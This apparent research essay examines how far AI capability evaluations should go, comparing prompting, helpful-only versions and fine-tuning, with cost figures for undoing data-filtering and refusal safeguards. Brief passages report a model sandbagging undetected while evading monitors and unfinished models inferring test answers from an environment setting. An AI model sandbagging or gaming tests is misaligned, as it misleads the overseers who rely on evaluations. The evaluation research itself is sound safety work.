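Applying the fine-tuned score to all 1,000 people would give an estimate of ten successes, about 50 times too many, while applying the prompted score to everyone would give 0.1, half the correct number. The fine-tuned score misleads only when someone applies it to people who can't train the model. An evaluator can avoid both errors by reporting both scores and stating which attackers each one represents. The remaining objections are the cost of obtaining the second score and the difficulty of estimating how many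 attackers belong to each group.

According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, serious harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. An attacker may also need equipment, materials or a way to distribute a weapon, and may already have tools that work better than the model. The institute's guide concerns the additional risk that a model introduces, so a high score on one task, however it was obtained, is weak evidence of danger if other obstacles would stop the attacker anyway. Fine-tuning raises the score on that task without removing the other obstacles.

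The institute's guide covers models that perform well at dangerous tasks and also those that "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. A low score from the unmodified model is therefore not enough to put it outside the guide's scope. The developer would also have to consider how easily the model could be modified and who could do it.

### Why closed weights may not protect for long

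The argument against fine-tuning closed models depends on the weights staying closed. A joint cyber assessment by UK AISI and the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The news site Forkast later reported that the weights were public. A test that used only prompting to represent K3's first users would have been out of date in under two weeks, because anyone with suitable hardware could then train the model.

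Theft of the weights would also let attackers fine-tune the model, without warning to the developer. A developer that skips fine-tuning in its tests because attackers don't have the weights is relying on its own security, so its claim that the model lacks a capability is only as strong as the evidence that nobody can steal the model. Good security justifies worrying less about theft but not ignoring it, because a developer can't withdraw a stolen copy or watch how the thief uses it.

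Another reply is that a skilled user may not need to train the model. AISI's published list of techniques leaves out fine-tuning, and AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. Separately, AISI found that letting AI agents use more computation during a test changed both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. If a user with a good scaffold and a large budget can get close to the fine-tuned score, that score overstates the user's ability by less than it first appears. An evaluator might even learn from a short training run what thousands of users would eventually find by trial and error.

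As the leap-year example showed, though, repeated attempts help only if the model has the ability in some form and the user can recognise a success. A user can sometimes supply missing knowledge by pasting in reference material. The reply is therefore stronger for cyber attacks, where an attacker can check whether an exploit works, than for laboratory advice that a novice cannot judge.

Attackers also have more time than evaluators. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and filed its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. An attacker can keep trying for as long as the model is available, and can use scaffolds that others invent after its release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute concedes that organisations may be unable to simulate an attacker's time, resources, infrastructure or niche expertise.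 Fine-tuning can help make up for a short test, because it can produce in days an improvement that might take much longer to reach by prompting.

The developer of a closed model can also use the time after release to watch for misuse, block accounts, repair safeguards and test again when a better scaffold appears. A developer that publishes weights gives up all of these options, so it has only one chance to find out what the model can do. The time argument is therefore much stronger for open weights.

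### What fine-tuning costs an attacker

Computing time costs very little, at least for small models. The most expensive safeguard to undo so far is data filtering, in which a developer removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The resulting language models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning aimed at restoring the knowledge. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

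Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of overcoming that resistance in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, they estimated that one such training run would take about ten hours on a single H200, a high-end AI chip. At $5 an hour, that comes to $50. Safeguards added after pre-training, such as teaching a model to refuse, can fail after a few hundred training steps.

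Several members of the team work at AISI, and their main experiment in October 2026 tested data filtering on a protein language model, which learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some leave viral proteins out of the training data to make the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

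Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. They compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation in which 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Filtering out viral proteins limited how much larger models improved on those proteins, with almost no effect on others. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 between the filtered ones. For other proteins, the gains were 0.232 and 0.231.

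The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. They counted an ability as recovered once the model scored as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Every size got there within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in the original training. The most expensive recovery, for the largest model, took at most $24 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and the team assumed that it would run at 34 percent of its maximum speed and cost 4 dollars an hour:

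$$\frac{24 \times 10^{18}}{0.34 \times 10^{15}} \approx 71{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 20 \text{ hours} \approx 80 \text{ dollars}$$

A filtered open-weight model is awkward to evaluate because a test of the published version will correctly show that the ability is missing, but someone with 80 dollars and the right data can restore it by fine-tuning. In Li and Liu's terms, the training may create the ability and not just elicit it, but that distinction matters little in deciding whether to publish the weights.

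The result is limited because Maiwald and colleagues measured skill at predicting viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm, and trained only one model for each setting. The price they report excludes the work of finding and preparing the data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, an earlier study of biological models, likewise found that fine-tuning could restore excluded knowledge quickly, but only in some cases. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) says the effort needed to undo a safeguard varies and is not always clear.

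Recovering the main ability also takes more computation in larger models, and in part of the range the computation grows faster than model size. When the protein models grew about fourfold, from 150 million to 650 million parameters, the computation needed rose nine- to sixteenfold. A similar increase in size, to 3 billion parameters, raised it three- to sixfold. Maiwald and colleagues think the computation required could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

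The cost would have to rise a long way to stop a determined group. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token. If a model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, training it on 305 million tokens, as in the language model estimate, would take about $9 \times 10^{19}$ operations and cost 300 dollars at the prices above. This is optimistic, because a large model must run on many chips at once, which leaves them idle some of the time. If the model also needed ten times as many tokens, and the chips ran at a third of the assumed efficiency, training would cost about 9,000 dollars. Failed attempts would add to that, but a small company or a criminal group could still afford the total.

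Skill and data are harder to measure in money. Maiwald and colleagues warn that a suitable training set may not exist and that some actors can't yet fine-tune a language model. Services such as Tinker run the hardware, which reduces the skill required, and a person who downloads an already modified model needs hardly any. Data may be a more lasting barrier. The protein models became good at a viral family mainly by training on that family, and did not readily generalise from others, so the team suggests controlling access to the most sensitive data. A realistic test should therefore match the attacker's data as well as their budget. Public data may be enough to represent an amateur, but a state laboratory might have data that no outside evaluator can obtain.

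### How far open-weight models lag behind

Even if a closed model's weights are never released, attackers may soon be able to fine-tune an open-weight model that is about as capable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight model on an index of many benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

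Part of that delay is time that has passed since release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. On their release days, earlier flagships were between 71 days behind (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days behind (DeepSeek-R1). These figures compare public models, and Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

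Other measures show a longer lag, especially for dangerous skills. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the lag on its general index has averaged four months since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, Barry put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cyber skills. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in its own cyber tests in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

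The measured delay also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a delay of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so those tests may understate the delay. For questions about misuse, the cyber figures are probably a better guide than Raschka's 93 days.

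Open-weight models trail closed models by several months, which gives a closed model's developer another reason to fine-tune it in testing. Doing so provides an early estimate of what attackers may be able to do once open-weight models catch up, while there is still time to prepare. People can also shorten the delay by training an open model on a closed model's outputs, as *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated.

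However, early warning is a weaker reason to require fine-tuning than direct risk. If a rival later publishes dangerous weights, the risk comes mainly from the rival's decision, and the rival's own tests should cover it. A protocol could reasonably require every open-weight developer to fine-tune before release and leave forecasting to governments or the few closed developers with the most capable models.

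The lag also weakens an argument open-weight developers might make, that their model adds no risk because a closed one reached the same score months ago. Almost nobody outside the company could train the closed model. To support the argument, the developer would have to compare its model after fine-tuning with what attackers can already get by prompting closed models and training older open-weight ones.

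## Is a version of the model that does not refuse enough?

Evaluators can compromise between prompting the released model and training it on dangerous tasks by testing a helpful-only version with good prompts, tools and repeated attempts. This estimates what an attacker could do if they can get past a closed model's refusals but can't change its weights. It may also be a fair estimate for attackers who can train the model, if refusals were the main thing lowering the released model's score.

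### What removing refusals fixes

When a model refuses a task, its refusal doesn't show how well it could have done. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign without human direction. The fully trained model refused, which was a good sign for its safeguards but didn't show whether it was capable of the task. The only evidence that it wasn't came from the helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse but still performed well below the level an autonomous campaign would need.

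Models can also hold back without refusing, by keeping an answer vague or leaving out the dangerous steps. A tester who counts only explicit refusals would record such an answer as a poor attempt. A helpful-only version should answer in full if its training removed this behavior too.

Some testers correct the score by arithmetic instead, which requires a guess about the questions that the model refused. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, includes a test of 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures. The released model scored 48.44 percent, or 63.46 percent after an adjustment for refusals. SecureBio adjusted its own scores for the model by leaving refused questions out of the count. If OpenAI did the same here, the model refused about 24 percent of the questions:

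$$1 - \frac{48.44}{63.46} \approx 0.24$$

Leaving those questions out assumes that the model would have done equally well on them. METR's alternative, counting every refusal as a success, would give about 72 percent. All three figures are above OpenAI's threshold of 36.4 percent, so the choice made no difference here. With a threshold of 60 percent, it would have decided the outcome. Testers would not have to guess if they put the refused questions to a helpful-only version.

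### What it leaves in place

A model that never refuses can still fail a test because the task has an unfamiliar format. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model follows an experiment on viruses that infect bacteria and must score how likely each possible mutation is to appear next. A model could understand the biology and still score the mutations badly. Some training on similar tasks would probably teach it the format, but removing refusals would not.

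Weak working habits can also make a model underperform in tests. General training favours behaviour that succeeds across many kinds of task, such as stopping once an answer looks right. An expert in a laboratory might instead run a control experiment, and an expert carrying out a long cyber attack might go back and try another route. A prompt can correct a habit that the tester has noticed, but training on successful attempts can also correct habits that nobody has thought to describe.

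The model may also lack a skill because the developer never trained it on that kind of work, or filtered the relevant material out of the training data. A helpful-only version would lack the skill too.

One result in the Astra card looks like a failure of format or habit. OpenAI gave the model sets of five candidate proteins. Exactly one in each set bound to a target, but the model wasn't told how many did. Both the released model and the helpful-only version scored 0.0 percent, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent. If success means naming the one that binds, picking one candidate at random would succeed a fifth of the time. The zeros therefore probably reflect how the model answered, for instance by naming several candidates or none, more than what it knows about proteins. The older model's lead may not be real either, because OpenAI found that some unfinished versions of its models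 had worked out the number of binders from the name of a setting in the test environment. OpenAI has retired the test.

Evaluators can provide some of the benefit of training by giving the model examples during the test. In a task about the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, OpenAI provided 5,000 sequences with known results and a computer to analyse them. The model can write a small statistical program, fit it to those examples and use it to predict new cases, without any change to its own weights. This works well for prediction problems with tidy data. It is less useful for judgement that builds up over many long tasks, because hundreds of transcripts of earlier attempts won't fit easily into a prompt.

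Removing refusals doesn't address sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose, either. Redwood Research accepted helpful-only testing on condition that the developer could show the model wasn't sandbagging, and that condition is becoming harder to meet. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being caught.

### Does a helpful-only version perform as well?

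A helpful-only version is a separate model, so its other abilities may differ from those of the model customers use. It could be worse if the developer put less work into a version it will never sell, or if the omitted training also taught something useful. It could be better if refusal training made the released model too cautious. OpenAI published scores for both versions of GPT-6 Astra on four biology tests.

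| Test | Released model | Helpful-only version | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Mutations in evolving bacterial viruses (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Protein binding (retired) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30% |

The helpful-only version did better on two tests, worse on one and the same on one. Some of these differences may be chance. The human protein test had 411 mutations, and OpenAI asked the model to predict about half of them. Its score, R², is the share of the variation in the results that the predictions explain. For a score of 0.40 on about 205 mutations, a rough standard error is

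$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.40 \times (1 - 0.40)^2}{205}} \approx 0.05$$

which is as large as the gap between the versions. OpenAI averaged over three sets of measurements and gave both versions the same mutations, so the real uncertainty about the gap may be smaller.

For bacterial viruses, the score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the mutations that appeared. If the score is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, the helpful-only version gave those mutations $e^{0.55}$, or about 1.7, times as much probability as the released model, and would need a further factor of $e^{3.18}$, or about 24, to reach the threshold.

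For the human protein test, OpenAI used the higher of the two versions' scores. This is sensible whenever both versions exist, because each score is a lower bound on what the underlying model can do, and it only requires running the test a second time. An evaluator who receives only the helpful-only version can't compare the scores and might underestimate the model on sale.

These four comparisons cover one model and one field, and the choice of version would not have changed OpenAI's conclusion in any of them. They suggest that a helpful-only version is a reasonable stand-in for the released model, but they don't measure how far either version falls short of a model trained on the same tasks.

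### Adler's argument for testing specialised versions

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks that testing only a version of the model that does not refuse underestimates the risk. His *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) argued that companies should train versions of a model for particular dangerous abilities, such as designing new biological weapons, to find out how capable someone could make the model. He wrote that only OpenAI had committed to this, and that public reports gave little evidence that it was doing so. For companies unwilling or unable to do this training, he argued for intermediate improvements.

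One commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the company releases it, because people keep building better scaffolds for AI agents, and these increasingly determine what the model can do. Adler agreed that scaffolds matter and that the best version usually comes later. But he said companies sometimes already have versions specialised for a field, which may outperform the general model, and they don't seem to test those either.

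This reply usefully narrows his demand. No one could fully meet the standard in the title of his post, because no company can test a version that nobody has built. But if a company has already trained a model for biology or security research, testing it requires no new training and shows directly what specialisation adds. The case for building a dangerous version solely for a test depends on who else could build one.

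Another commenter, Daniel, recalled that when he worked on early tests of dangerous capabilities in 2022, he told colleagues the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. They agreed that fine-tuning would come later, and almost three years on he was surprised that it still wasn't normal practice. A weak test can do harm if it gives a company false confidence, but it can also produce alarming results, which are worth having even if a stronger test would have produced them sooner.

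The *Financial Times* made a similar complaint about OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had promised specialised misuse tests, which need custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts, but had run them only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on the newer o3-mini, OpenAI mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a certain biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. Testers had only days to examine o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. They also sometimes tested checkpoints, or unfinished versions of a model, and a former technical employee called this bad practice.

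OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also replied that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that the company follows best practices and documents them openly.

OpenAI was right about the standards, but its claim of openness is less convincing. According to The Decoder, the o3-mini report showed that fine-tuning had helped an older model with a biological task, but not how much it would help the model OpenAI was releasing.

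An evaluator who has to choose what to ask for first could reasonably treat access to a helpful-only version of the model as the minimum and fine-tuning as a bonus. A single helpful-only version improves every test in which the model might refuse, whereas task-specific fine-tuning has to be redone for each field. But this order is based on value for effort, and helpful-only access may not be enough to support a claim that the model can't do something.

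### What the companies' frameworks require

OpenAI used to treat fine-tuning as a general method, but now ties it to the access attackers would have. A 2023 beta version of its safety framework said that fine-tuning or other domain-specific changes may better elicit a model's capabilities. The next version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes tests meant to approximate what the attackers in its threat model could extract. Testers use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The framework gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released".

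Fortune (2025) reported that Adler welcomed the update overall but criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. The text supports his criticism for closed models. For open models, OpenAI followed the text's own example a few months later by testing a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss.

Tying the test to expected access follows the argument from realism, but it has a weakness when the danger is theft. OpenAI requires stronger security for models at its "High" capability level, meaning those that would significantly increase existing risks. If a test without fine-tuning wrongly places a model below that level, the company may guard its weights less carefully, making it more likely that a thief will obtain them and do the fine-tuning the testers left out. This matters most for a model that tests just below the High level, because one that tests above it already gets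 the stronger protection.

The framework also addresses the specialised versions that worried Adler. In a footnote, OpenAI says that a model fine-tuned from one below the High level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. Someone has to test the specialised version, at least briefly, to find out whether there is such a reason.

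OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities and uses safety margins to allow for the uncertainty. It gives the example of OpenAI treating a model as past a threshold, without direct evidence, because the company couldn't rule this out. This makes up for some under-elicitation, but only if the testers recognise that the result is in doubt.

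OpenAI's rules may soon change again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*. The Astra card, which followed in September, still used the 2025 definition of Critical cyber capability.

Anthropic has gone further in removing methods from its rules. Its original policy included using 1 percent of compute for elicitation, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If that meant 1 percent of training compute, the budget for a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations would have been $10^{24}$, about 11,000 times the $9 \times 10^{19}$ operations in the 300-dollar fine-tuning run estimated earlier. Compute would therefore hardly have limited the testers. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the figure with a general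 requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, explaining that specific methods can become outdated.

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now prescribes no method of elicitation. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and to publish a report every three to six months with its evaluations, their results and its reasoning. Outsiders can criticise a weak test, but they can't point to a rule that it breaks. Outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic's oversight trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk.

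The policy's industry-wide recommendations still give developers a reason to learn what fine-tuning could do. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers couldn't cause a catastrophe, including with "stolen or modified model weights". A developer could do this by showing that its security would stop the theft. To argue instead that a stolen model would be of little use, it would need to know how the model performs after fine-tuning.

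### What the companies report doing

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, assessed the elicitation that eight developers had reported by late 2025 against the EU Code's requirements. The table gives the institute's main findings.

| Developer and model | Helpful-only version | Tools or scaffolds | Repeated attempts | Task-specific fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
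| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | In tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | 5 in a virology test | Not listed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes, but tests not specified | Yes | 12 in cyber tests | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not listed | Yes | 10 to 50 in cyber tests | Not listed |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

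OpenAI's entry does not make it entirely clear whether the testing included training on the tested tasks. The institute lists "custom post-training" and gives helpful-only versions as the example, but the term could also cover such training. Google DeepMind focused on attempts and scaffolds. On tests of AI research, it tried two ways of dividing about 32 hours: 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours.

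The Future of Life Institute compared what companies disclosed, so a company may have done more than it reported. The gaps are still troubling because the five developers that reported no such testing include Meta and DeepSeek. Their models in the comparison, Llama 4 and R1, have public weights and so most need a test that includes fine-tuning.

Helpful-only testing has since spread to more kinds of risk among the leading closed developers. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 in its test of influence campaigns, as it had with Opus 5. OpenAI reports helpful-only results for the most advanced biological abilities because it has trained its models to refuse in many of those areas. It also gave SecureBio a helpful-only checkpoint of GPT-6 Astra. In a test in which an agent must rebuild published biological AI models, that checkpoint reached 83 percent of the original performance,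 compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In cyber security, OpenAI got a decisive answer by prompting. It gave GPT-6 Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. It barred its experts from offering ideas. After 29 hours, the model had built a working attack from previously unknown flaws. Experts found that this build of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so OpenAI asked the model to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The company concluded from this and other tests that the model had reached the Critical level.

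Fine-tuning could hardly have changed that decision, since the model had already crossed OpenAI's highest threshold. More elicitation might have revealed faster or cheaper attacks, which would help in designing safeguards, but OpenAI could tell without it that strong safeguards were necessary. Daniel's "worse than useless" is therefore too harsh for a test with a positive result.

In biology, by contrast, OpenAI relied on low scores. The model fell short of the threshold on every test for the Critical level. OpenAI describes using data, tools and helpful-only versions in these tests, but does not describe training the model on the tasks, so the scores may understate what it can do. The thresholds are also uncertain, because OpenAI calls several of them preliminary and bases them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Training the model on similar prediction tasks would test whether the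 gap between score and threshold reflects a limit of its ability or only a lack of practice.

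## How much does fine-tuning add to a model that is not hiding anything?

When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on dangerous tasks in 2025, the training added little once the testers had removed the model's refusals and given it a web browser. Biology training raised scores by about two percentage points on average, and cybersecurity training produced a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Earlier studies found much larger gains, but mainly from basic fine-tuning, which developers now do before they sell a model. All these results come from models that either attempt the task or openly refuse, and a model trained to hide an ability could gain far more.

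### Gains measured in training compute

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare, because ten more points in mathematics may take more skill than ten more in general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into the extra computation the original training would have needed to get the same result.

Suppose a developer trains a model with $C$ operations, and a new technique raises its score from 50 to 60 percent. Without the technique, reaching 60 percent would have taken $C'$ operations. Then

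$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

If $C$ is $10^{23}$ and $C'$ is $5 \times 10^{23}$, the gain is 5. The table gives some of the team's estimates for techniques published by 2023.

| Technique | Changes the weights? | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost, as a share of the original | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
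| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | No | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| A scaffold that plans and revises code | No | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Training to use a web browser (WebGPT) | Yes | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Training to use five tools (Toolformer) | Yes | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
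| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Yes | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

These estimates show how the costs of prompting and fine-tuning differ, but not which works better, because each row comes from different tests and models. Fine-tuning has a one-off cost, while the prompting methods make every answer more expensive. An evaluator who asks a few hundred questions can easily afford the extra expense, but an attacker who wants millions of answers might save money by fine-tuning the model.

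The largest gain by far came from teaching a model to follow instructions, which is basic fine-tuning. Step-by-step reasoning has also moved from prompts into training, since today's reasoning models do it by default. Much of the gain the team measured is therefore already built into a model when evaluators receive it.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had limited confidence in the individual figures. Many of the figures are lower bounds from comparisons between a model that used the technique and a larger one that didn't. Toolformer, for example, beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The measure assumes efficient training, so the ratio would overstate Toolformer's gain if GPT-3 had been trained inefficiently. A gain of 20 on one test also doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the computation, because a calculator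 helps with arithmetic but not with history.

### Basic training and better scaffolds on the same model

In 2024, METR compared the effects of a developer's training and a tester's scaffolding on GPT-4. It used 195 tasks of 12 kinds, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering difficult science questions using the web. The agents could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and their performance had levelled off by that point.

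With a simple scaffold, the base model completed 5 percent of the tasks (±2 points at 95 percent confidence). The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after instruction training and other refinements, completed 30 percent (±6 points) with the same scaffold. METR calculated a difference of 26 points from unrounded scores, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 added when using METR's best scaffold.

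METR then improved the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and had the model propose eight actions at each step. A second copy of the model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The score rose to 38 percent, again with a margin of 6 points. This gain of 8 points was not statistically significant. If the two results were independent, the margin on the difference would be

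$$\sqrt{6^2 + 6^2} \approx 8.5$$

so the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 16 points.

The 26-point gain is good evidence for METR's rule that testers need at least basic fine-tuning. That figure may be too high, because METR spent only a day or two writing prompts for the base model and chose some task types partly because a related agent had managed a few of them. The study is weaker evidence about task-specific fine-tuning, because METR never trained the model that carried out the tasks. OpenAI's service at the time offered only training by imitation, and METR thought full access to the weights might have produced much stronger results.

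METR also tried two scaffolds published by other developers, and both did noticeably worse than its own simple one. A poor scaffold can therefore lower a score. A tester who compares a fine-tuned model with a badly scaffolded original will credit fine-tuning with an improvement that a better scaffold could have produced.

### What biology training added to gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment did include task-specific fine-tuning, at the scale of a strong attacker. Wallace and colleagues assumed this attacker had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is more than 3,000 times the $300 estimated earlier for a training run.

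After removing the refusals, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model in biology. The training covered searching the web while reasoning, answering biology questions, and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Early tests had shown the largest gap between the model and human experts on this last task. OpenAI added this material after METR (2025), an outside reviewer of the method, asked for data closer to the test.

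The table shows the scores in percent as the team added each step. The comparison model, o3, was one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time, and the team tested a helpful-only version of it with a browser. The definition of the expert score varies by test.

| Test | Released model | Refusals removed | Plus browsing | Plus biology training | o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 80 |
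| Long-form questions about biological threats | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 20 |
| Mistakes in published procedures | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 54 |
| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

Removing refusals accounts for most of the rise on the long-form questions, and browsing accounts for nearly all of the rise on practical knowledge. The biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points. If testers had stopped at a helpful-only version with a browser, they would have reported an average of 48.1 percent across the four tests, compared with 50.3 percent for the fully trained model.

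Even these small gains are uncertain. The test on published procedures has 108 questions, so a gain of 2.6 points amounts to about three more correct answers. If the model answered each question once, the 95 percent confidence interval around its final score runs from about 20 to 37 percent. On the same test, the score fell by four points when the team removed refusals. That could be chance, or the training could have made the model somewhat less capable.

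Wallace and colleagues write that the trained model beat o3 by one point on the test of practical knowledge, but by their own scores it was 1.2 points behind. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also ranks o3 first on that test. On questions about mistakes in published procedures, where the extra practice should have helped most, the trained model was still 11 points behind o3 and nearly 26 behind the experts.

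Extra computation at answering time didn't close the gap. The team had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but this didn't improve its results on practical knowledge or troubleshooting. Voting helps only when a model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

In further tests by SecureBio on four sets of biology questions, the trained model did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. But in a wider assessment that included agent tasks and manual red-teaming, SecureBio judged it less reliable than o3 and weaker in depth.

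### Why cybersecurity training added even less

For cybersecurity, the team used hacking challenges in which the model has to break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 school-level, university-level and unrated challenges, and kept the professional ones for the final test. Training raised the professional score slightly, but the result was within the margin of error of the original model's, and OpenAI put it 3 points below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

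The steps that had helped most in biology could add little on cyber tasks. The original model never refused one, so there were no refusals to remove. It had a browser, but even after training it didn't try to browse in 74 percent of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent.

Most of the remaining failures were not specific to hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misread tool output or gave up on a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in general agent skills, so a little more practice on hacking challenges was unlikely to fix these problems.

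The team also tried having the model imitate successful solutions from a stronger internal model and saw no improvement. Having the model choose the best of several actions at each step helped only slightly. None of the additional methods raised the score by more than four points.

The way OpenAI scored the challenges may have hidden some of the benefit of training. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. Suppose a model solves a challenge in one attempt out of five, and training raises that to three out of five. The chance of at least one success in 12 attempts goes from

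$$1 - 0.8^{12} \approx 93\%$$

to almost 100 percent. A gain of 40 points on single attempts then appears as a gain of 7. This scoring suits an attacker who can try again freely, but understates what training would do for one who has a single chance.

To see how far repeated attempts could go, the team fitted a curve to its results:

$$\text{share solved} = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of attempts, $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that fail in the same way. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only ten independent ones. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. A well-funded group could make that many attempts on its own computers while searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract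 attention.

### Why the trained model stayed below o3

The experiment doesn't establish why gpt-oss remained behind o3. OpenAI had trained both with similar methods, so additional reinforcement learning probably had few easy improvements left to make. gpt-oss may also have lacked knowledge. Wallace and colleagues think many harmful abilities depend on combining facts about the world, and that further pre-training might add more than reinforcement learning did.

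A comparison with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, counts against a simple version of that explanation. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. It did not do this for o4-mini, yet the two models scored about the same on biology once the team had removed their refusals.

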